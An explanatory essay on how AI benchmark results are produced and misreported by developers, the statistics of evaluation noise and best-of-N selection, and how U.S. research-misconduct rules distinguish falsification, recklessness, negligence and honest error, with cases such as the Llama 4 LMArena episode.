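# Accountability for misreported AI evaluation results

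## What is an AI evaluation result, and how can a report of it be wrong?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or of how it behaves when it has the chance to do harm. A tester gives the model tasks, grades what comes back and reports a figure. Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. The well-known benchmark GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. An evaluation result is the score or finding from testing a particular model in a particular set-up. The set-up matters because the same model can score 63% or 99.9% on the same benchmark, depending on how the tester runs it.

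Companies that build AI models publish evaluation results for their own models, mostly on launch day. The results appear in an announcement and in the system card, a longer document that describes the model's tests, abilities and risks. Some of these self-reported results give a materially inaccurate picture. Someone may have doctored a figure, handled test data carelessly, made an honest mistake, or announced something that the evidence did not yet support. Who should answer for the error, and how severely, depends on which of these happened. But any complaint about a score must first identify what is wrong with it, which is hard to do without knowing how the score was produced.

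### One score, from test to launch table

OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table of results on about forty benchmarks, including a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with ordinary people. The ARC Prize foundation, which built the benchmark, ran the test itself and published the full figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

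A tester first has to choose a model to test. Training produces many saved versions, called checkpoints, and the one tested may differ from the one customers get. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that the checkpoint and most other settings are typically still changing in the last days before a launch (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*).

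A result also depends on the harness, the software, tools and settings used to run the model on the test. ARC Prize used two. Its standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

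The tester also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. Effort made little difference with the adapter, where scores ranged from 96.7% with no reasoning to 99.9% at the "high" setting, with 98.6% at maximum.

The number of attempts also affects scores in other rows of OpenAI's table. On SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, Astra scored 88.0% with one try per task and 99.2% with up to four. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one needs to know how many tries Astra had.

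Someone or something must then grade the answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay from a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, describes the usual methods: a short program that looks for the chosen letter, a suite of software tests, or a second AI model acting as judge. The choice of judge and strict rules about format can each change the score noticeably. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% over Epoch AI's 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because it often failed to give its answer in the required form.

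By this stage one model has several scores on one benchmark, and the company decides which to publish. At OpenAI, Forlini reports, separate research teams calculate their own metrics and pass them to a central team for publication. The note beneath the Astra table reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which is the adapter score at maximum effort. The figure was later changed to 99.9%, the adapter score at high effort, so OpenAI may only have replaced one true score with a higher one.

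In the finished table, Astra's 99.9% stands beside 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI states in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, but not that Sol's score came from the standard one, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched pair without the caveat. OpenAI told Forlini that "things like harness, reasoning level and other factors inform evals."

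### Four ways for a report to be inaccurate

The simplest fault is a reported number that nobody obtained. Invention is the extreme case, but a typing error misleads the reader just as much. Around the Astra launch, François Chollet of ARC Prize gave the standard-harness score as 66% in a post, while the foundation's table has 62.7%. The 66% could be a slip or a figure from another run. Outsiders can seldom tell, because they do not see the runs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), an audit of more than 100,000 published results, found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so there would rarely be a second measurement to check an invented number against. Missing scores are just as hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models have no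 published GPQA Diamond score, and that outsiders cannot know whether their developers never ran the test or withheld the result.

A number can also be real but come from an invalid test, one that did not measure what it was supposed to measure. The best-known cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. An agent with web access may also find the answers online during the test. Faults like these raise scores, but many others lower them. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models returned empty or cut-off answers. For one open model, a host did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so three supposedly different levels gave the same performance.

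Sometimes the test is sound, but the score belongs to a different model or set-up from the one the reader has in mind. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters screened each prompt, and those that touched on subjects such as cybersecurity or biology were refused or sent to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when questions passed to another model counted as failures. The higher figure is a fair score for the two models together, which is what many customers use, but it is the wrong score for Fable 5 alone. Vals AI, an outside tester, disclosed the substitution in a note in *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Results can also be mislabelled by mistake. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the same release,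 Anthropic corrected the model's name on figures in three sections, along with one wrong effort level.

Last, a score can be correct and correctly labelled but still not support the conclusion someone draws from it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the press to the "AGI era" at the Astra launch. ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system's capacity to learn anything a person can learn, just as efficiently. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and it repeated this about Astra. Nobody disputes the 99.9% score, so re-running the test would not settle the dispute over what the score shows.

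### How much disagreement is innocent

When an outside tester gets a lower score than the developer did, often none of these faults is the cause. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions its makers could have asked. The score is then an estimate with a standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. For a true score of 80% on 198 questions, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 percentage points, so about 95% of honest measurements would fall between 74.4% and 85.6%.

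Miller splits this error into two parts. One comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark, and the other, re-run noise, comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second try. When two testers use the same 198 questions, they share the first part, so only re-run noise can make their scores differ. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, re-run noise makes up two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). If the same share held for a model with a true score of 80%, two testers who each ran the benchmark once and reported honestly would get scores 5 or more points apart about one time in eight.

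Real tests show similar variation. Epoch AI ran an open model from OpenAI on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and settings and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant. Scores varied by about as much even when it changed nothing. Competing companies can also publish different scores for the same model without misreporting. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI lists Astra at 64.6%, while Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists it at 68.1%. The software vendor Vellum puts the standard error on that benchmark at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so chance alone could explain the gap. Self-interest would not, because Anthropic gave its competitor's model the higher score.

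This weakens many claims to first place. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI lists Astra at 96.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, a lead of between one and two questions. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for analysing test scores, re-examined a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

Noise cannot explain every gap between scores, though. Repeated runs reduce the noise that comes from the model, and a large enough gap exceeds the noise from both sources. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran it 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not establish which ones, since those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and other details.

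Epoch AI has data on whether that case is typical. It compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight models, taking from each developer the best performer that Epoch had tested. For each model, it tested whether the two scores differed by more than chance would explain, at the usual 5% threshold.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
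|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. That is decent evidence against large-scale inflation on this benchmark, but weaker evidence against small inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a published score had to be roughly 4 to 6 points above Epoch AI's for the difference to be significant, so a developer that added 2 points would most likely have gone undetected. Mistral's figure came from a third party, with the company's endorsement. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were above Epoch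 AI's, and the average difference across all seven was about 1 point. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, six or more would be above it about one time in sixteen. This is therefore a hint of inflation at most, and it could arise simply because developers tend to publish results from their best setting.

The sample is also narrow. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, and because it includes only one per developer, it missed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet discrepancy. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent ranking, provides one spot check for 2026. It puts Astra at 96.1% to 96.3%, slightly above OpenAI's own figure. But GPQA Diamond is a very simple benchmark, made up of questions with four options. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to repair real software, Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11%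 and another model's by up to 15%. In the wider record, Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement. It is unclear how many of those differences are errors, because 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

### Who relies on the scores

Buyers use evaluation scores to choose a model, and investors use them to judge which company is ahead. Forlini notes that a high ranking also helps a company hire engineers, and that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. Regulators use the same results in their assessments, and researchers base arguments about AI progress on them.

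When a developer overstates a model's abilities, a buyer pays for work the model cannot do, and a competitor that reported its results honestly loses the sale. Most of the people harmed chose to rely on the reported result, and a buyer can at least try the model on a few tasks before signing a contract.

When a test understates how dangerous a model is, the harm falls on people outside the company. Developers use tests of hacking or biological knowledge to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules, and released it with stronger protections and a block on advanced hacking tasks. If the tests had scored Astra too low, OpenAI might have released it without those safeguards, and an attack would have hurt people who had never read the launch results or bought anything from OpenAI. Developers are also less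 likely to catch this kind of error. A faulty harness that lowers a coding score embarrasses the company, so it will look for the fault. The same fault in a danger test produces a reassuring score, which people at the company are slower to question.

Both can occur in the same figure. OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit software flaws from the summer of 2026, and listed 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for the older Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI says the 5.5% was an artifact of a limit on the number of turns, which customers using the maximum setting would not face, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. But OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level it does not sell for Sol. If the footnote is right, the 5.5% makes Astra's score look seven times as high as Sol's when it was a little over three times as high, and makes Sol, which customers were already using,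 look half as dangerous as it was.

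## What separates falsification, negligence, honest error and an implausible claim?

Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 83% on a coding benchmark. The correct score is 71%, but a bug in the grading program marked blank answers as correct. An outsider who re-runs the test can show that 83% is wrong and may find the bug, but can't tell from the re-run whether an employee planted the bug, noticed it and kept quiet, or never knew it was there. These are very different accusations, which lawyers and research-integrity officers rank by what the person wanted, what the person knew, and what a careful person would have found out.

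### The ladder of fault

The most serious fault is intentional falsification, in which an employee rigs the grader to produce a false score and wants readers to believe it. The accuser has to prove the purpose as well as the act. Evidence of purpose usually comes from messages or from the version history, which records who changed each line of code and when. It would be suspicious if someone loosened the grader an hour after a disappointing run and gave no reason, but a message asking for "something above 80" would be much more incriminating.

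Knowledge is easier to prove than a wish to deceive. Suppose instead that nobody planted the bug, but the employee who prepares the launch table finds it the day before and publishes 83% anyway, perhaps only because the announcement is due in the morning. The accuser needs to show only that the employee knew before publication, so dates matter most. A run log automatically records each test, with its settings and score. If the log has a corrected score of 71% from the night before, and a message shows that the employee saw it, there is little room to dispute that the employee knew.

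Recklessness is going ahead despite a known and serious risk. For example, a colleague warns the team leader that the grader may be passing blank answers, and the leader publishes the score without checking. The leader doesn't know that the score is wrong. The warning, plus some sign that the leader read it, is the proof of recklessness.

In a negligence case, nobody warned the team about the error. The team didn't look at the answers, and a competent team would have. The accuser doesn't have to prove what the team was thinking, but must prove what competent developers do, that this team didn't do it, and that doing it would have caught the error. The last of these is easy to prove here. The bug added 12 points, so 12% of the answers were blanks marked as passing, and a random sample of 20 answers would have included at least one of them about 92% of the time. Proving what competent developers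 do is harder, because AI evaluation has few agreed procedures.

A team that read 20 answers and happened to see no blanks made an honest error. Its best defence is a record of the check, and correcting the error quickly also helps. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted the mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Such a quick withdrawal is consistent with an honest error but doesn't prove one, because someone who falsified a result and fears exposure also has reason to act quickly.

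An honest error can also become a knowing misstatement after publication. This would happen if the unlucky team discovered the bug a week after launch and left the 83% figure on the website.

### The federal definition of research misconduct

A U.S. regulation on health research, 42 CFR Part 93, sets out a detailed version of these distinctions. The current text comes from the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). It took effect on 1 January 2025 and governs allegations that institutions receive on or after 1 January 2026.

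Under this rule, research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. An earlier edition of the rule defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Falsification covers tampering with equipment or processes, and changing or leaving out results so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking someone else's ideas, results or words without credit. The rigged grader is clearly falsification. Omission is harder to classify, because a developer that publishes only the best of several true scores has also left results out. This was one complaint about Meta's Llama 4 launch in 2025, although Meta had labelled the version it ranked as experimental.

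Federal regulations (eCFR) set three requirements for a finding of misconduct. The act must be a "significant departure from accepted practices of the relevant research community". The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution or the department must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. This standard is lower than the one in a criminal trial, but the most likely explanation can still fail to meet it. If the evidence made deliberate rigging of the grader 45% likely, negligence 35% and honest error 20%, an allegation of rigging would fail.

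The requirement of a departure from accepted practices works poorly in a young field. If most AI companies publish their best score from any effort setting, a company that does the same has hardly departed from accepted practice.

*§ 93.223*, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints regulations, defines acting knowingly as acting "with awareness of the act", so an investigator doesn't have to find a wish to deceive. *§ 93.231*, on the same site, defines acting recklessly as showing "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism", which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A team leader who ignored a warning about the grader could argue that the known risk was of a wrong number, not of falsification.

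Negligence doesn't count as misconduct under the rule, so the distinction between carelessness and recklessness matters a lot. When the department consulted on the new text, several commenters asked for examples to help institutions tell the two apart, and the department responded by rewording the definition of recklessness. Unlike negligence, honest error and differences of opinion are excluded by name. The department had proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it because most people who commented on it thought it unnecessary.

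Institutions have to judge from the evidence whether an error was honest. *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), from the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees these cases, suggests asking whether a competent scientist could plausibly have made the mistake, whether it happened once or repeatedly, and, if there were many errors, whether most of them pushed the data towards the hypothesis. Investigators should also consider whether the person took reasonable steps to correct the data, and whether someone who readily admits the mistake tries to explain it.

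When an AI company's errors mostly raise its scores, that is weaker evidence of fraud than it looks, because developers search harder for faults that lower a score than for faults that raise one. Suppose a company makes 20 mistakes, ten in each direction. If it catches eight of the mistakes that lower scores but only two of those that raise them, it publishes ten mistakes, eight of which raise its scores. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable about one time in eighteen, yet nobody at the company lied. Checking so unevenly may well be negligent, but it isn't fraud.

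### Why the rule seldom reaches a launch post

The regulation binds institutions that apply for or receive support from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, for biomedical or behavioural research. A company that applied for a federal health grant to test a diagnostic model would be covered for that research, even if it never got the grant. OpenAI is not covered when it tests Astra on games and coding tasks at its own expense. A launch post reporting those tests is exempt because of how they were funded. Its informal style would not exempt it, since the definition of a research record includes online content. Other federal agencies have misconduct rules for the research they fund, with a similar limit.

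Statutes on false statements can still apply to private firms, whatever their funding. A company could also adopt the federal definitions for its own staff, but even under the federal rule the institution investigates first and the department oversees, so the company would start by investigating itself.

In August 2026, people argued publicly about whether academic norms should bind AI companies. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results found by an internal version of Astra, including a tighter limit on how densely spheres can be packed in high-dimensional space. OpenAI staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness, and the complaints that followed were about credit.

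Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University (not the Miller of the error-bars paper), objected that the sphere-packing paper presented a technique he and a collaborator had published in 2016 as its first new idea. The sphere-packing paper did not cite them. Miller wrote in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that a web search for the technique had returned the 2016 paper as its first result. He suggested that either OpenAI had been careless about citations or its system had been unable to find them, and said he would like to think it was inability. Neither carelessness nor inability would be misconduct under the federal definition.

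Miller was harsher in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, where he accused OpenAI of overriding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said this "points to research misconduct". His evidence for intent is circumstantial. He argues that the literature on the subject is too small for anyone to have overlooked the paper, and that the problem looks systematic. However, his written statement does not go past the second page of OpenAI's document.

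Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found a similar problem in another of the ten results, whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and later changed the wording. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with the paper's citations, and blamed the company's publicity. He argued that OpenAI now takes full part in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. The company replied that it was already "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper. Miller had still not received an answer on 16 August.

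The disagreement is over whether OpenAI met academic norms, which it did not claim to be exempt from, and nobody has the job of settling it. At a university, Miller could have taken the allegation to an integrity officer with the power to secure drafts and messages. OpenAI's announcement refers respectfully to the signers of the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which, Scientific American reports, sets out what its authors value in mathematical research and how AI threatens it. The declaration does not give anyone the power to make a company hand over its records.

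### Why "implausible" belongs to a different scale

A claim is implausible when the published evidence for it is too weak, given how far it departs from established results. This is a fact about the claim, whereas intent, recklessness and negligence are facts about the person who made it. New evidence can make an implausible claim plausible without changing anything about that person.

Suppose a developer makes a claim so startling that only one in a hundred like it is true. An outside tester then re-runs the test, using a method that every true claim passes and 5% of false ones pass by luck or some flaw. If the claim passes, the probability that it is true rises from 1% to about 17%. If it passes a second check with the same error rate and unrelated flaws, the probability rises to about 80%, but neither result changes the developer's state of mind on launch day.

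The Navier–Stokes announcement of September 2026 shows that the two scales can diverge. OpenAI said that an internal system had solved this famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Many mathematicians would have had good reason to doubt the claim on the company's word alone, but OpenAI released a proof that a computer can check. The proof did not settle a dispute over credit with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working privately on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Checking the proof cannot establish what people at OpenAI knew, or when. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster contacted the company on 3 September, having heard that information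 about his and Alpöge's progress had reached it.

An implausible claim may be true, careless or fraudulent. When outside testers could not reproduce the scores announced for the model Reflection 70B in 2024, that failure alone did not show which of these it was. A plausible claim can also be a lie, since a developer could add 2 points to its real GPQA Diamond score without raising suspicion. A developer that reports a guess of 71% without running the test has fabricated a result, even if 71% turns out to be right.

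When critics have no access to the company, "implausible" is often the right word. They can use it without accusing anyone, and the developer can respond with better evidence.

### If the harm is the same, why does motive matter?

A customer who bought the model because of the 83% score has lost the same money whether someone rigged the grader or a careful team had bad luck. This is the case for strict liability, under which whoever causes a harm is liable without proof of fault, as manufacturers often are for defective products. Strict liability also puts the responsibility on the developer, who has the logs and can check a score with far less effort than thousands of readers can. If liability instead depended on what the company knew, the company would have a reason to avoid finding out, for example by never opening the answer files.

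Much of this is right about correction. Nobody should have to read a company's messages before it takes down a wrong number, and the federal rule lets institutions acknowledge that data may be unreliable without finding misconduct. The same principle could extend to refunds for customers who relied on the score.

Punishment is different, partly because intent affects how far the harm extends. An accidental bug in a grader casts doubt on that grader's scores, but if an employee rigged the grader, every other result that employee handled is also in doubt. This is one reason the Office of Research Integrity recommends reviewing a person's other papers and grant applications.

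Equal punishment would also discourage confession. Suppose a team discovers its own bug a month after launch, and there is a one-in-ten chance that an outsider will ever find it. If an admitted mistake carries the same penalty as a fraud that outsiders expose, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is a tenth of the penalty for confessing.

Strict liability makes sense for a mistyped figure or a wrong label, but not for ordinary sampling error. About one properly measured score in twenty differs from the true value by more than the usual 95% margin of error. A launch table of about forty benchmarks, like Astra's, should therefore contain roughly two such scores, one of them too high, even if the team made no mistakes.

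The case for strict liability is stronger in tests of dangerous abilities, where a refund would not help the people harmed. Strict liability also has an advantage where nobody has settled what reasonable care involves, as in much of AI evaluation, because an accuser has no standard by which to prove negligence. A strict duty to correct misreported results, with penalties that depend on fault, is probably the best combination for now.

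### Can an outsider ever show intent?

Outsiders mostly can't apply the upper rungs of the ladder, because they can't read a company's messages or open its run logs, and a critic might call those rungs useless for that reason. Miller, for example, could not tell carelessness from inability. Even full access to the logs has limits. OpenAI's logs could show exactly when its agents started on the Navier–Stokes problem, but not which rumours had reached the people who started the agents.

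Some investigators do get access to internal records, though, and the federal rule helps them when evidence is missing. If a respondent deliberately destroys relevant records after learning of an allegation, or refuses to hand over records the respondent claims to have, that is itself evidence of misconduct. An investigator can therefore ask for the run log and draw conclusions from the response. But the investigator needs the authority to ask, and nobody outside the company has that authority for a launch post unless a court or regulator steps in.

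An institution must prove misconduct, but it doesn't have to rule out an honest error for which nobody has offered any evidence. Once an investigator has shown that an employee changed the grader just before the final run, the employee needs to give some support for a claim that it was an accident.

Outsiders without that access can still show that a score is wrong, how large the error is, and that the developer has not explained it. They should not allege falsification until inside evidence appears, but they can sometimes prove negligence from public material alone, for instance when a company skips a check that its own system card describes as routine.

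The table puts the categories side by side. In the rows on falsification and honest error, the burden of proof follows the federal rule.

| Category | Test | Typical evidence | Who bears the burden of proof | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional falsification | The person wanted the record to be false | Messages; unexplained changes in the version history | The accuser | Correction, sanctions, and a review of the person's other results |
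| Knowing falsification | The person knew before publication that the record was false | Run logs and messages dated before the launch | The accuser | Correction, sanctions, and a review of the person's other results |
| Reckless falsification | The person knew of a serious risk and went ahead | A warning, and proof that the person read it | The accuser | Correction and sanctions, usually lighter ones |
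| Negligence | A competent developer would have prevented the error | Missing checks; the company's own procedures; common practice | The accuser, who must also establish the standard of care | Correction, compensation where customers lost money, and better checks |
| Honest error | The developer took reasonable care and was still wrong | Records of checks; a credible explanation; prompt correction | The accuser must still prove misconduct; the accused offers evidence of error | Correction without punishment |
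| Implausible claim | The published evidence does not yet justify belief | A very large jump in scores; missing details; failed re-runs | The developer making the claim | Suspended belief and an independent test |

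## When does picking the best score become falsification?

Suppose a company runs its new model five times on the same coding benchmark and gets 69.2%, 70.1%, 70.6%, 71.4% and 72.9%. It publishes 72.9%. The model did earn that score, so nobody invented or altered anything, but readers will assume it normally scores about 73%, when its average is 70.8%. The federal rule treats leaving out results as falsification if the record then misrepresents the research. Whether this company has falsified anything therefore depends on what it told readers, what it knew, and whether 2 points matter to its claim.

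### How much luck adds

If a model's scores follow a bell curve from run to run, the best of several runs will exceed the model's true average by a predictable amount. That amount is the standard deviation of the runs (their typical spread) multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of runs. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Runs | Factor | Average gain from publishing the best (points) | Chance of beating one run of an equally good rival |
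|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 | 95% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 98% |

The last column can be worked out by counting scores. If one company runs its model 20 times and an equally good rival runs its model once, each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the rival wins one time in 21. The first few extra runs help most. Going from one run to five adds 1.7 points, and the next fifteen add only 1.1.

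A standard deviation of 1.5 points is realistic for tests in which a model works as an agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's answers. A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They warn that many reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that a tester needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Detecting half the improvement takes four times as many runs because averaging reduces noise only by the square root of the number of runs.

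Choosing among different versions of a model is more defensible, because some versions really are better. Suppose 20 versions differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each score carries noise of the same size. The winner will score about 4 points above the group's average, and half of that will be luck. Customers get a model about 2 points better than the average version, but the published score overstates its ability by about 2 points. The company can remove the overstatement by using one set of runs to choose the version and then publishing the winner's score from a new run.

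Luck raises the best score less when the versions resemble each other. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, point out that related versions tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together. In their scenarios, 27 related versions required the same extra margin of proof as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The range is wide because the similarity is hard to measure, even with full access. In one family of five models, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 on the score used for ranking, because the smaller of two benchmarks contributed most of that score's noise. Outsiders can't measure the similarity at all because they never see the losing versions.

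Selection makes a result materially inaccurate when the bonus from picking the best score is large compared with the claimed lead. A bonus of 2.8 points would be trivial compared with Astra's lead over Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but it is four times Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on GPQA Diamond. Even so, selection may hardly matter for small leads. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model beat the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 lacked statistical support even before accounting for selection.

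### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025. The announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his weblog, mentioned an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into chess-style ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the 1417 placed Maverick above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

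The version of Maverick that people could download was different from the one scored on LMArena, which Meta's own chart described as "optimized for conversationality". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed this out on the Monday after the launch in a post that VentureBeat quotes, and he called the results "fake". That goes too far, since the voters and their preferences were real, but the score belonged to a model that Meta had not released.

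At the same time, an anonymous forum poster claiming to be a Meta researcher made the more serious accusation that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the last stage of training. Nobody verified the post. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said of claims that Meta had trained on test sets, "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He said early faults in the software running the models had caused the uneven quality that users reported.

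This denial did not cover the LMArena version. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel acknowledged that version in a statement to The Verge, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, calling it "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". Forlini later conflated the two accusations in a summary saying that Meta denied boosting its scores with an internal version.

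In a statement on 8 April, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to appeal to voters, and that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and promised to test the released version, which ranked 32nd according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The Verge noted, however, that Meta had not broken any explicit rule.

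In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This could be much worse than the LMArena episode. Meta had labelled the LMArena version, but if several versions earned the other scores it published under the name Maverick, readers had no way of finding out.

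LeCun's remark is evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't establish who did it or what they intended. He had said earlier that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand. He was also starting a company built on a rival approach and regards language models as a dead end. On the other hand, he had worked at Meta for more than a decade and was criticizing his own employer's record. Meta has admitted only to the customized LMArena version.

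LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and that many people left. In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. Fortune (2025) links Zuckerberg's change of strategy to Llama 4's weak performance against OpenAI's and Google's models, and does not mention misreporting. The weak performance and the misreporting could both have played a part. Research vice-president Joelle Pineau also left, but not as a result of the affair, because she announced her departure the week before the launch.

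If LeCun is right, an entire organisation suffered the consequences, including people who had never worked on a benchmark. He did not name anyone as responsible for the fudging.

### What LMArena's private tests allowed

Three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) suggested that selection on LMArena went well beyond one model. The paper used data on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find models that companies were testing privately, the researchers also collected a sample of the site's anonymous contests from January to March 2025. They identified 27 from Meta shortly before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. A company could test many versions at once, withdraw those it didn't want and publish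 the score of one.

The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The researchers could count Meta's versions but couldn't see the scores. The claim that Meta published the best of 27 is therefore a reasonable inference, though Yang and Chen repeat it as fact.

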